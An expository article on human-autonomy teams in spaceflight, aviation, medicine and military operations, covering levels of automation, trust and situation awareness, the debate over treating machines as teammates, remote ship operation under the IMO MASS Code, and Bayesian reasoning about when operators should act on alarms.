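# Human-autonomy teams in spaceflight, aviation, medicine and military operations

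## What is a human-autonomy team?

A human-autonomy team consists of at least one person and at least one autonomous system that have distinct roles and depend on each other to reach a shared goal. Engineers are developing such teams for spacecraft, aircraft, hospitals and armed forces, where trained people often act on unclear information and a wrong action can kill. A 1991 NASA report by Malin and colleagues already described an astronaut or flight controller and an intelligent system as a team whose members cooperate, but the phrase "human-autonomy team" became common only in the late 2010s.

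*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs and colleagues, 2025) describes one such team, part of a US military research programme, in which a single person on the ground works with several satellites in orbit. A neural network that learned by trial and error steers the satellites. The operator watches from the ground station and can send scripted commands that override the network. A run-time assurance system, which is a simple, verified monitor, also overrides the network before it breaks a safety limit, and the operator can change the monitor's settings. The operator could hardly steer every satellite by hand at once, and the network needs someone to set the mission and to step in when events fall outside its training.

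### Automation and autonomy

Automation is a machine carrying out functions that its designers fixed in advance. The run-time assurance monitor is automation because it checks the network's next action against a limit and intervenes if the action risks violating it. Autonomy is a machine's capacity to choose among courses of action under uncertainty, without step-by-step instruction. The network has some autonomy, since nobody specified which manoeuvre it should fly in each situation.

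Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, illustrate the difference with a pilot. The pilot sets a heading and an altitude on the autopilot as readily as a passenger picks a floor in a lift, although the pilot's life depends on the machine. The same pilot would probably recoil at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. The autopilot's job is narrow and easy to check, whereas the drone has to respond to threats that nobody can list beforehand, and the pilot has to believe that it will help when needed.

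Lyons and colleagues concede that the distinction depends on the observer, because all these machines are deterministic algorithms. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's report for the US Air Force, goes further and treats artificial intelligence as a form of highly capable automation. This is practical because the committee expects the difficulties found in forty years of experiments on people and automation to continue with more capable machines.

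A person is in the loop when the machine waits for their decision, and on the loop when the machine acts while they monitor it and can intervene. The satellite operator is on the loop, but would be in the loop if the network needed approval for each manoeuvre.

However, two operators may both be "on the loop" when only one of them can act in time to prevent an accident, because the term is used in different ways. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, a study of remote supervision, applies it to operators who can make decisions during critical events and leave routine operation to the machine. The National Academies reserve it for systems so fast or so busy that nobody expects a person to catch an error before it happens. The person can only switch the system off or change how it behaves afterward.

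### Levels of automation

A system rarely has a single level of automation. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A machine can take over most of one function and almost none of another.

Suppose the satellites automatically photograph a drifting object, and software labels it as debris or a working spacecraft. Gathering and analysis are then highly automated, but the operator still decides whether to send a satellite closer and sends the command. By contrast, the run-time assurance monitor's analysis is little more than a comparison with a limit, but it acts immediately and without human approval.

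Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-level scale to describe how far decisions are automated. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the option within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

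*Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment on target identification, shows how designers can move one function along this scale without moving another. Each participant monitored four software agents under four conditions, in varying order. The agents detected objects in all four, but the conditions differed in who decided whether an object was friendly, neutral or hostile.

| Condition | Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
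|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | Detects the object | Identifies it and updates the map |
| Advice | 4 | Detects it and suggests a type | Reviews the suggestion, identifies the object and updates the map |
| Consent | 5 | Detects it and marks a type | Confirms or changes the mark |
| Veto | 7 | Detects it and marks a type | May review the mark and change it |

Moving from advice to consent to veto requires less of the person. When the system gives advice, the person still has to make the identification. When it needs consent, the person only has to confirm the system's identification, and when the person has only a veto, doing nothing is in effect agreeing.

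### Situation awareness, workload and trust

The person has to follow events well enough to do whatever the machine does not. This is usually called situation awareness. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, defines it as having three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For the satellite operator, perception is seeing that one satellite's battery voltage has dropped. Understanding is realising that the network has turned the solar panels away from the Sun to keep the camera on its target. Projection is working out that the battery will run low before the next radio contact. An operator may well notice the drop without understanding its cause or projecting its effect, and a larger voltage display would not help much with either.

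Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited attention and time. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants supervised a growing number of drones. They found three drones manageable and more than six harder. Part of the reason is that each added drone needs its own health checks and sensor monitoring, while the number of possible interactions between drones grows faster than the fleet. Going from three drones to six raises the number of pairs from three to fifteen. The experimenters therefore let participants command drones in groups, which kept them on the loop, supervising the fleet without having to steer each aircraft.

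Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An operator trusts the labelling software in this sense if they expect it to recognise a working spacecraft, knowing that a mistake could cause a collision. Reliance is how the operator then uses the label. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do in the current situation. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) also sets this as the ideal for spacecraft. If the software labels sunlit objects well and shadowed ones badly, an operator who trusts it equally in both cases is badly calibrated, even if that level of trust suits the software's average performance.

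Trust and reliance usually go together, but not always. Lyons and colleagues describe an experiment in which a path planner proposed new routes for a drone. When participants could see the reason for a proposed change, they complied twice as often, and their trust no longer correlated with their compliance. A remote operator may also rely on a machine without trusting it much. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* points out that such an operator has less information about the scene than someone standing in it, and so has to rely on the machine more.

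### Two definitions of the team

Researchers have many terms for how people work with machines, and most of them overlap. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) distinguish human-machine interaction, collaboration, teaming and symbiosis, among others, and rate human-autonomy teaming high on both collaboration and autonomy. The important distinction is between using a machine and teaming with it, and researchers have defined it in different ways.

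O'Neill and colleagues (2022) defined human-autonomy teams to decide which experiments to include in a literature review. McNeese, a co-author, summarises the criteria in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*. The members must work interdependently towards a common goal, and at least one must be an autonomous agent with a unique role and a significant degree of agency, meaning latitude to act on its own initiative. The people must also recognise the machine as a member with its own role. O'Neill and colleagues required agency of at least level 5 on the ten-level scale, so the agents in the target experiment would have enough agency under consent and veto but not under manual and advice. Seventy-six studies met the definition, all of them simulations.

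Some evidence supports a threshold in that region. The experiment *Is it me or is it us* compared agents with no, partial and high autonomy. Participants felt more like a team with a partly autonomous agent than with one that had no autonomy, but high autonomy did not strengthen that feeling. Beyond the threshold, other factors such as collaboration and humanlike cues mattered more to them.

The threshold's weakness is that the scale measures who has the final say, not how much the machine has to work out. A run-time assurance monitor follows a fixed rule, yet it ranks near the top of the scale because it overrides the network without asking anyone. O'Neill and colleagues can probably exclude it on other grounds, since few operators would recognise a safety limit as a colleague, but the exclusion would then depend on what operators recognise rather than on the threshold.

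Lyons and colleagues ask for more. Their definition has five elements:

- agency: the machine has the capability and authority to act;
- communication: it can exchange information with its human partner;
- intent: what it communicates lets the person understand what it is trying to do;
- shared mental models: person and machine work from compatible pictures of the task, the division of labour, and each other's strengths and weaknesses;
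- interdependence: each needs the other's work.

The satellite network plausibly meets O'Neill's test, but whether it meets this one depends on what the operator's screen shows. A network that flies well without indicating its next manoeuvre has agency and interdependence, but it does not convey intent.

That is a demanding standard for such machines, because networks that learn by trial and error are hard to predict or explain. Lyons and colleagues give an example that somewhat weakens the case for their own requirement. In a video game used for research, software learned to fly a spacecraft that spun as it moved. Nobody could say what the spinning was for, but human partners cooperated with the software anyway. Presumably a person needs to understand only the intentions that affect the joint task.

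There is a good case for studying accidents with the definition at the start of this section, which requires only distinct roles, interdependence and a shared goal. A definition that also required clear communication would exclude a pilot and a machine that misunderstand each other, and with them the failures most worth studying. It is better to treat communication and shared mental models as aspects of teamwork that can be good or poor.

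### The dispute over the word "team"

Some researchers reject the word altogether. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the disagreement to two computing pioneers in the 1960s. J. C. R. Licklider inspired the idea of the machine as a partner, while Douglas Engelbart saw it as an extension of the person, under the person's control. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, the best-known later proponent of Engelbart's view, prefers "supertool".

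Clifford Nass, a communication researcher, contributed to both sides of the debate over whether machines can be teammates. In 1996 he and his colleagues reported that people whose results depended on a computer saw it as more like themselves, rated its information more highly and conformed to it more. A decade later he and Victoria Groom argued that a robot has no sense of self, no humanlike understanding of its partners and no needs of its own to set aside for the group. Shneiderman quotes their verdict with approval in *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book: "Simply put, robots fail as teammates." Groom and Nass reasoned that calling a robot a teammate leads people to expect it to fill a human role, and that they are then disappointed. In *What's the Best Role for a Robot?*, Groom (2008) modeled the conversational abilities that a robot teammate would need, and found them so hard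 to achieve that she questioned the goal itself.

The critics object that a machine pursues an objective its designers gave it and does not care whether the mission succeeds. They also object that no inquiry can hold it to account. Shneiderman cites Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who warns that humanlike robots create false expectations of robot responsibility.

Defenders of the word "team" accept much of this. The National Academies committee considers a machine part of a team if it takes on a role and functions interdependently with the other members. The machine need not resemble a person, and designers should not encourage people to think that it does. The committee compares such machines to animals. A handler and a search dog depend on each other, but nobody holds the dog responsible when something goes wrong. Calling a person and a machine a team also doesn't settle who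 is in command, since human teams have leaders too. The committee says that teammates need aligned goals but admits that the meaning of "aligned" is unclear. For a definition, it seems enough that the person's work and the machine's work serve the same outcome.

So the two sides disagree less about machines than about how the word affects people and designers. *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a collection of essays, returns to the question, which the field has not settled.

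Calling software a "teammate" draws designers' attention to failures that are easy to miss in a tool. In one series of experiments, which both the National Academies and Lyons and colleagues discuss, a software pilot worked with two people to fly a simulated drone and photograph targets. The software could communicate in restricted English, but it did not anticipate what information its partners would need. They had to ask for it, and the team processed targets more slowly. The human members then also stopped anticipating what their teammates needed, and coordination broke down across the team. A designer who thinks of the software as a tool will check that it answers correctly, but may never check whether it provides information before people have to ask.

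Describing a machine as a colleague may make people worse at supervising it. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gave documents with built-in errors to 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. The documents were identical, but some managers read that an "AI tool" had produced them and others that an "AI employee" had. The label made no detectable difference across the whole sample. But among the 23% whose organisations already listed AI agents on their org charts, managers who read "employee" caught about 16% fewer errors than those who read "tool" and asked for further review about 44% more often. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI system.

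Working with budget documents is very different from working in a cockpit. Wiles and colleagues also did not randomly assign which organisations put AI on their charts, so other differences between the workplaces may explain part of the pattern. But the result closely fits the critics' fear that a supervisor who half-believes the machine is answerable will check it less, while the organisation still holds the supervisor to account. Wiles and colleagues suggest pairing each AI agent with a person who is ultimately responsible for its work. An operations room could adopt this rule whichever word it prefers.

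## What makes an environment operational?

An operational environment is a setting with trained users, ambiguous information, physical hazards and a safety risk from improper action. This description opens *Operator-agnostic and real-time usable psychophysiological models of trust, workload, and situation awareness* (2025), a paper from a University of Colorado Boulder group that studies how people supervise autonomous systems in space. The paper gives spaceflight, aviation, medicine and military operations as examples. It cites no earlier source for the description and describes all four features in a single sentence, so the list works better as a summary of typical cases than as a set of strict criteria.

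### The four features

Trained users have learned the task, the equipment and the emergency procedures before they do the real work. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe needs no preparation, and most office workers learn new software as they use it. Training matters most when no written procedure fits the situation. *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems* (Feary and Roth, 2014) gives the example of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, when an earthquake and a tsunami cut off all power to several of the plant's units. The operators had no procedure for this, so they connected car batteries to sensors to find out what state the plant was in, and an untrained person would probably not have known which sensors to power.

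People usually train for years for the job but only briefly for the machine, which makes teamwork difficult. A fighter pilot flying with an autonomous aircraft would need to understand its capabilities, limits, current mode, planned actions and level of confidence, according to *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*. Ordinary flying experience teaches little of this. Lyons and colleagues say that how best to train people for such teamwork is an open question, and they warn against expecting a new team to work without error from the start.

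Experiments rarely reproduce the long training that real operators receive. The Boulder group's ten participants studied a slideshow, took a quiz and completed at least ten practice runs before they supervised a simulated space habitat. That is enough to learn the controls, but the experiment gives little idea of what an astronaut's years of preparation would add.

Information is ambiguous when it fits more than one account of what is happening and those accounts call for different actions. Office workers also face ambiguity, but they can usually resolve it by asking. In *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness*, Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues built an experiment around ambiguity that the 15 participants could not resolve by asking. They steered a simulated spacecraft towards a space station for 50 seconds, then had 20 seconds to set the spacecraft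 to 100 or 200 volts, whichever matched the station.

An autonomous system recommended one of the two settings, and was sometimes wrong. The participants also had a gauge whose needle started at 150 volts, jittered, and drifted towards one of twelve values between 100 and 200. If the needle drifted to 100, a participant could confidently overrule a recommendation of 200. If it drifted to 155, the gauge gave little evidence for either setting. The participants knew that the system used information they couldn't see, so when they disagreed with it, they couldn't tell whether it was wrong or had better information.

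A hazard is a source of physical harm, such as the vacuum outside a cabin, a surgical instrument or a live weapon. Most office errors lose money or damage a reputation, and people can often correct them, for example by reissuing a wrong invoice. Hazards make it dangerous for a team to learn by trial and error, and they remain present while the team thinks. They are also the feature that is hardest to reproduce in a laboratory. In the habitat experiment, participants earned a small bonus for every second that the cabin air stayed within limits and lost some of it for every second that it did not. This gave them a reason to care, but the air posed no physical danger to them.

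The remaining feature is a safety risk from improper action, which means that what the operator does can create the danger. An airline passenger is as exposed to a crash as the pilot, but very little the passenger does or fails to do will cause one. Improper action includes omissions, so an operator who watches a machine make a mistake and does not intervene has also acted improperly.

US aviation figures that Feary and Roth reproduce indicate how rare such mistakes have to be. The regulator's scale calls an event "probable" if it happens between once in 1,000 and once in 100,000 operating hours, and "extremely improbable" if it happens less than once in a billion. Suppose that a person and a machine together make a certain serious mistake once in 10,000 hours. An office worker who puts in 2,000 hours a year would see it about once in five years and might think the system excellent, but an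 airline that flies a million hours a year would see it about 100 times a year. Aviation requires catastrophic failures to be so rare that an operator can work with a machine for a whole career without seeing one, and so learns almost nothing about them from experience.

Some of these features contribute more to the difficulty than others. Feary and Roth point out that automation has done well where designers could describe and control the environment in advance, as with driverless trains. A train can kill people, and trained staff run the line, but a closed track with known stops leaves little to interpret. This suggests that ambiguity causes much of the difficulty in teamwork with machines, and that hazards and training alone do not make it hard. Cars with driver assistance lack a different feature, because their drivers face hazards and ambiguous traffic but few have had any training in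 supervising the machine.

### The eight features of naturalistic decision making

An older and longer list comes from research on naturalistic decision making, which studies how experienced people decide in real settings. Judith Orasanu and Terry Connolly set it out in the opening chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), which grew out of a workshop sponsored by the US Army. They objected that most laboratory studies examined one person weighing a fixed set of options against stable goals at a single moment, which is seldom how people make real decisions.

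One of their examples is a fire commander who arrives at a four-storey apartment building and sees no smoke. He looks through a basement window, notices a fire in the laundry chute, and sends crews to the first and second floors to put it out from above. They report that the fire has already spread higher. Smoke then pours from the eaves, so the commander calls for another unit, stops trying to put out the fire and orders a room-by-room search. Everyone gets out, but the building is gutted.

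The table applies each of the eight features to this fire and compares it with the Boulder group's list.

| Orasanu and Connolly's feature | In the fire | Counterpart among the four features |
|---|---|---|
| Ill-structured problems | The commander first has to work out what kind of fire it is | Ambiguity |
| Uncertain, dynamic environments | The fire spreads while the crews respond | Ambiguity, but not the change over time |
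| Shifting, ill-defined or competing goals | Saving people replaces saving the building | None |
| Action and feedback loops | The crews' report corrects the first plan | None |
| Time stress | He has minutes to decide | None |
| High stakes | Lives and homes | Hazards and safety risk |
| Multiple players | A commander, his crews and a second unit | None |
| Organisational goals and norms | The fire service's rules and priorities guide him | None |

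Orasanu and Connolly leave training out of the eight features because they treat it separately. In their view, how well people decide depends on both the task and what they know about it. They call the eight features a description, not a strict definition, and do not expect any one setting to have all of them at their worst. The Boulder group's list is usefully narrower in requiring a physical hazard. That excludes another of Orasanu and Connolly's examples, a computer company deciding whether to rush a product to market, which "high stakes" alone would include.

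Time stress is probably the most serious omission from the shorter list. People under time pressure reason more simply. Studies of fire commanders found that they considered very few options, perhaps only one, and checked it by imagining how it would play out. A commander would have little time to use a machine that offers five options with a probability for each, though it would suit laboratory experiments on the moment of choice.

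Shifting goals create a problem specific to teams with machines. When the commander ordered the crews to search the rooms, they understood at once what this meant for their earlier task. A machine designed to minimise damage to the building might keep fighting the fire, and perform well by its own measure, until somebody changed its objective.

Feedback loops matter because people often act partly to learn something. A doctor may prescribe a drug both as a treatment and as a test, since a patient who recovers probably had the disease the drug cures. Software that scores the drug only as a treatment will undervalue it.

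The Boulder group acknowledges in *Psychophysiological Models of Cognitive States Can Be Operator-Agnostic* (Richardson, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) that people in operational environments often have to team with multiple agents, both human and machine. The National Academies committee notes that members of a military team may come from different specialisations and need different information, so a fact that one member knows is of no use unless it reaches the member who needs it.

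With more participants, organisational norms are needed to settle whose instructions take priority. In 2002 two aircraft collided near Überlingen in Germany after an automatic collision-avoidance system and a human air traffic controller gave one crew conflicting instructions. Feary and Roth attribute the accident partly to ambiguities in the procedures for using the system. The rules for dealing with the crew's ambiguous information were themselves ambiguous, and only the longer list includes such rules.

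### Spaceflight, aviation, medicine and the military

Both lists describe what these workplaces have in common, but they are less helpful in explaining why a design that works in a hospital might fail in a cockpit. To explain that, it helps to know whether the team can stop and wait, whether anyone can help it, whether somebody is trying to deceive it, and who gets hurt if something goes wrong. The entries below describe typical cases, and each domain has exceptions.

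| | Spaceflight | Aviation | Medicine | Military operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains, and for how long | Astronauts: about two years of basic training, then more for the mission | US airline pilots: usually 1,500 flight hours before they qualify | US radiologists: nine years or more, including medical school | Weeks to many years, depending on the role |
| Time to act | Seconds in docking, days for some slow faults | Seconds to minutes | Seconds in anaesthesia, days for many scans | Seconds in missile defence, days in planning |
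| Feedback | Detailed, but only where there are sensors | Usually fast | Often late, sometimes never | Often poor, because the enemy hides results |
| Safe state | Often for uncrewed craft, rarely in launch or landing | Only on the ground | Often, except in surgery and emergencies | Sometimes, but waiting can expose troops |
| Help at hand | Mission control, with a delay that grows with distance | A second pilot and air traffic control | Usually colleagues nearby | Commanders, if communications work |
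| Adversary | Rarely | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Who bears the harm | The crew, if there is one | Crew, passengers and people below | The patient | Troops on both sides and civilians |

An airliner cannot stop in the air, so a crew that does not understand what the automation is doing has to keep flying while working it out, and has to finish before running out of altitude or fuel. A radiologist who doubts a machine's reading of a routine scan may face equally ambiguous information, but usually has time to set the scan aside, compare it with an earlier one or ask a colleague.

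However, the radiologist has less chance to learn from mistakes. A pilot whose autopilot climbs when it should descend can see the error on the altimeter within seconds, but a radiologist who wrongly accepts a machine's "no tumour" may not find out for years, if ever. Another of Orasanu and Connolly's examples shows the same problem without a machine. A banker with agonising facial pain went to an emergency room, where the doctor suspected stress. A dentist later replaced two fillings, and a root-canal specialist treated a third tooth. A neurologist then recognised a nerve disorder within five minutes, but the emergency doctor presumably never found out.

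Feedback also affects how much expertise helps. Orasanu and Connolly report that experts do much better than novices at interpreting ambiguous signs in their own field. In one study, experienced nurses recognised life-threatening infections in premature babies 24 to 48 hours before laboratory tests could confirm them. But experts have little advantage in combining large amounts of data to predict highly uncertain outcomes, particularly where they never learn how their predictions turned out. Computers usually do better at this. It would be sensible for the person to notice and interpret signs and the machine to combine the data, but this is harder to achieve when the machine also chooses which signs the person sees.

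Spacecraft vary most in whether they have a safe state. After a fault, many uncrewed craft can turn their solar panels towards the Sun and wait for instructions. A crew with a leaking cabin cannot safely wait, and answers from mission control take longer to arrive the further the crew is from Earth.

Of the four domains, only military operations routinely involve an adversary. Orasanu and Connolly mention this under uncertain environments, since an intelligent opponent can plant false information, but it deserves more emphasis. Unlike fog, an enemy can seek out the conditions in which a camera fails. An enemy who learns that a machine mistakes one kind of vehicle for another can deliberately expose it to the kind it misidentifies, so the machine's error rate in peacetime tests may be a poor guide to its error rate in war.

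The people at risk often do not decide how far to rely on the machine. A pilot shares the passengers' danger, but a radiologist who misses a tumour is not physically harmed. For an armed drone with autonomous capabilities, the European Defence Agency (EDA) counts civilians around the target area among those whom the AI affects. These civilians have no training, cannot see the screen and have no way to object. Operators may be more attentive when they are in danger themselves, but the danger does not make their information any clearer.

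Differences within a domain can be as large as those between domains. An anaesthetist has seconds to act and instruments that respond at once, and so has more in common with a pilot than with a radiologist. Designers would therefore do better to fill in a table like this for each task than to rely on the name of the profession.

### How the features combine

Organisations put trained people in charge of machines partly because they expect those people to catch the machines' errors. To catch an error, a person needs some evidence that does not come from the machine and enough time to act on it. In an ambiguous situation under time pressure, the person has weaker evidence and less time, so their training may help least when the organisation is relying on it.

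The docking experiment has this conflict built in. The jitter in the gauge died down during the 20 seconds, so a participant who waited got better evidence but had less time left to use it.

Feary and Roth describe a real crew in this position, whose Boeing 737 crashed near Amsterdam in February 2009. The aircraft was approaching the airport with a faulty radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground, on the captain's side. The crew knew about the fault, and it did not affect their ability to fly the aircraft by hand. But they did not recognise that the false readings were going to the autothrottle, which controls engine power. The autothrottle gave less thrust than the approach needed, and the aircraft stalled.

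The autothrottle's display used the same message for the behaviour the crew would have expected at that stage of the approach and for what the autothrottle was actually doing. So the crew's training, their knowledge of the fault and the display did not distinguish normal operation from the beginning of an accident. Boeing had advised against using the affected autothrottle for approaches when an altimeter had failed before the flight. But it did not regard the fault as a safety hazard, and so did not add training or stronger alerts.

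The details of the Amsterdam crash are unusual, but it fits a general pattern. Feary and Roth cite Boeing's count of 75 fatal accidents in the worldwide commercial jet fleet between 2003 and 2012, most of which involved no major component failure.

An organisation that tests its operators only on clear cases can badly overestimate how many of a machine's errors they will catch. As a hypothetical example, suppose trained operators catch 90% of errors when the evidence is clear and 20% when it is ambiguous, and 80 of every 100 errors occur in ambiguous situations. That proportion is plausible because the conditions that confuse a sensor often confuse a person too. The operators would catch 18 of the 20 clear errors and 16 of the 80 ambiguous ones, or 34 in all, while the organisation would expect them to catch 90.

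### Remote ships as a boundary case

The master of a cargo ship traditionally commands it from the bridge. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, or MASS Code, which allows the master to work from a control centre on land. If people are on board, the master should be too. The Code has applied on a voluntary basis since July 2026, and a binding version should come into force in January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

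Piloting a ship from a desk on shore has two features of an operational environment, qualified operators and ambiguous information, though it may not obviously look like one. The survey company OMS Group employs certified master mariners to pilot uncrewed vessels from Singapore, according to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026). Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, notes that one operator may read an unclear radar signal as an immediate threat and another as something manageable. Remote operators also lose the informal cues people get from each other in person, while delays and limited bandwidth can widen the gap between what the ship does and what they expect.

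The physical hazard is harder to locate, because nothing in the control room is likely to hurt anyone. But a collision could kill people on another vessel, and people in the water may drown if a master fails to send help. It makes sense to look for the hazard where the action takes effect rather than where the operator sits. Remote ships then qualify, as do drones and satellites that people control from the ground. Counting only hazards at the operator's location would exclude much of military operations and spaceflight, which the Boulder group clearly meant to include.

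But all four features were present when the master stood on the bridge, so they do not explain what changes when the master moves ashore. *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, by Leite Neves da Luz, describes the change better with the term "capability gap", which means that someone is responsible for a ship but lacks the information, time, authority or means to fulfil that responsibility.

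Several of the Code's provisions address this gap. Only one master should be responsible at a time, and a new master should have enough time at handover to understand the situation. An override of the navigation system should be simple, immediately available and independent of the system it overrides. Ships also need rescue equipment that works without a crew, since a master ashore cannot physically help anyone in danger.

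A control centre may also look after several ships. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes vessels that navigate themselves and notify a shore crew when they need support. The time the crew has for one ship then depends partly on what the others are doing, whereas a master on the bridge has only one ship to handle. DNV, which certifies ships, writes in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* that safety depends on the ship, the control centre, the data link and the people together.

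Remote operation may also have all four features during only part of a voyage. An uncrewed survey vessel alone on a calm, open sea endangers almost nobody, and stopping its engines may well make it safe. In a crowded harbour, the same vessel can hit another ship, or block one if it stops. This difference will soon matter in Singapore, where the port authority and the company Ocean Infinity plan to test remote and autonomous operations in port waters, as CNA's *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations* (2026) reports.

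## When should an operator act on what the machine says?

An alarm or a recommendation is evidence, and an operator should act on it when the hazard is probable enough to justify the downsides of acting. That probability depends on both how reliable the alarm is and how common the hazard is, so an operator who knows only that an alarm is "99% accurate" cannot tell whether to believe it.

### How often an alarm is right

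Suppose a hazard is present in 1 case in 1,000, and an alarm sounds in 99% of cases with a hazard and 1% of cases without one. In 100,000 cases there are 100 hazards, and the alarm sounds for 99 of them. It also sounds in 999 of the 99,900 safe cases. A hazard is therefore present in only 99 of the 1,098 cases where the alarm sounds, or about 9%.

This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. It is quicker with odds. Before the alarm, the odds of a hazard are 1 to 999. The alarm is 99 times as likely to sound with a hazard as without one, so the odds become 99 to 999, which is again a probability of about 9%. A hazard is now about 90 times as probable as before, but still unlikely because it was so improbable at the start. Silence is far more conclusive, since only one of the 98,902 silent cases contains a hazard.

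| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| The alarm catches every hazard | 9% |
| False alarms fall from 1% to 0.1% of safe cases | 50% |
| The hazard is present in 1 case in 100 | 50% |

When hazards are rare, a designer makes alarms more believable mainly by reducing false ones. Catching the last 1% of hazards may save lives, but it barely changes the probability that any given alarm signals a real hazard.

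*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2015) uses this arithmetic to explain why military operators sometimes switch off equipment that did well in testing. Its invented example is a cargo scanner that flags 90 of 100 explosive items and 500 of 10,000 harmless ones. The scanner looks excellent to its developer, but only 15% of the 590 alarms the operator sees are real. Hospital alarms have a similar problem. In *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, a study of surgical wards, 83.6% of the alarms based on a single vital sign were false.

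### Weighing the two mistakes

An alarm that is usually wrong may still be worth obeying. Let p be the probability of a hazard, given all the evidence. An operator who acts risks acting needlessly, which happens with probability 1 − p and costs C_needless. An operator who does not act risks missing a hazard, which happens with probability p and costs C_missed. Acting has the lower expected cost when p × C_missed is greater than (1 − p) × C_needless, which rearranges to:

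p > C_needless / (C_needless + C_missed)

The same rule can tell a doctor whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extended it to cases where the doctor can also order a test. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) applies the same principle of lowest expected cost to classification software.

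The cost of each mistake is how much more is lost than with the right choice in the same situation. If a fire destroys 60 units' worth of equipment when the crew ignores it and 10 when they respond at once, the cost of missing it is 50, because the other 10 are lost either way.

Suppose a monitor indicates that a patient is bleeding internally after surgery, and such alarms are right 9% of the time. Suppose also that pausing a blood-thinning drug would be enough to stop the bleeding, and that missing a real bleed does 50 times as much harm as pausing the drug needlessly. The threshold for pausing it is then 1/51, or about 2%. Since 9% is above the threshold, the doctor should pause the drug even though the alarm is probably false.

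Now suppose that only a second operation would stop the bleeding, and a needless operation does 20 units of harm. The threshold rises to 20/70, or about 29%, so the doctor should look for more evidence before operating. One more sign would justify operating if it were a little over four times as likely in a patient who is bleeding as in one who is not, and if it did not depend on the same measurements as the alarm.

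Gathering evidence has drawbacks too, so Pauker and Kassirer set two thresholds. The doctor should do nothing below the lower one, treat above the upper one, and test only between them. If a scan counts as a loss of 1 unit and is always right, it is worth doing in this example at any probability between 2% and 95%. At 9%, the expected loss is about 18 for operating at once, 4.5 for doing nothing and 1 for scanning first. But this assumes that the patient can wait. If the delay lost a bleeding patient 40 of the 50 units, the expected loss from scanning would rise to about 4.6, and the scan would no longer be worthwhile.

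The two versions of this case need different rules. Always following the alarm works when the response is to pause the drug, but when the response is to operate, it would mean about ten needless operations for every patient who was bleeding. Waiting until the operator is sure avoids those operations but leaves the drug running in patients whom a pause would have saved.

The decision is easier when the system can wait in a safe state. For an uncrewed satellite that can do this, a false alarm wastes a few hours of work, so the operator can act on weak evidence and investigate afterward. An airliner's crew has to weigh the danger of acting on a false warning against the danger of continuing to fly while they check it.

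### Following a recommendation

The same reasoning applies when a machine recommends one of two options. In the docking experiment described earlier, a participant had to choose 100 or 200 volts. Suppose both are equally likely to be correct beforehand, and the system, which is right 80% of the time, recommends 200. The gauge alone would make the participant 70% sure of 100. If the system and the gauge err independently, the odds are 12 to 7 in favour of 200, a probability of about 63%. The participant should follow the system if both mistakes are equally bad. But if wrongly choosing 200 volts does three times as much damage as wrongly choosing 100, the threshold for choosing 200 is 75%, and the participant should choose 100.

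*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) gives a simpler rule for cases where only accuracy matters, which is that people should follow the machine when their confidence in their own answer is lower than the machine's accuracy. Employers can easily distort this choice by penalising workers for relying on the machine, because workers will then sensibly keep some answers they know are less likely to be right. People may also rely on the machine more than the rule recommends. According to *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person may rationally accept advice from a machine less accurate than they are because the small gain from working out the answer is not worth the effort.

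### When a human check adds safety

When a person checks the machine's advice, the chance that both fail is the machine's error rate multiplied by the person's chance of missing the machine's errors. Using the person's average error rate instead could understate the risk, because the cases that mislead the machine may also be the hardest for the person.

The table shows a hypothetical machine that gives wrong advice in 100 of 10,000 cases.

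| Who checks | Machine errors missed | Correct advice wrongly overruled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A person with separate data, who misses 10% of errors | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| A person with the same data, who misses 60% of errors | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| A person with separate data, who overrules more often | 10 | 99 | 109 |

The person in the third row may be as skilled as the one in the second, but sees the same misleading data as the machine. Near Amsterdam, for example, a faulty altimeter was feeding the autothrottle, so anyone who checked one against the other would have found that they agreed.

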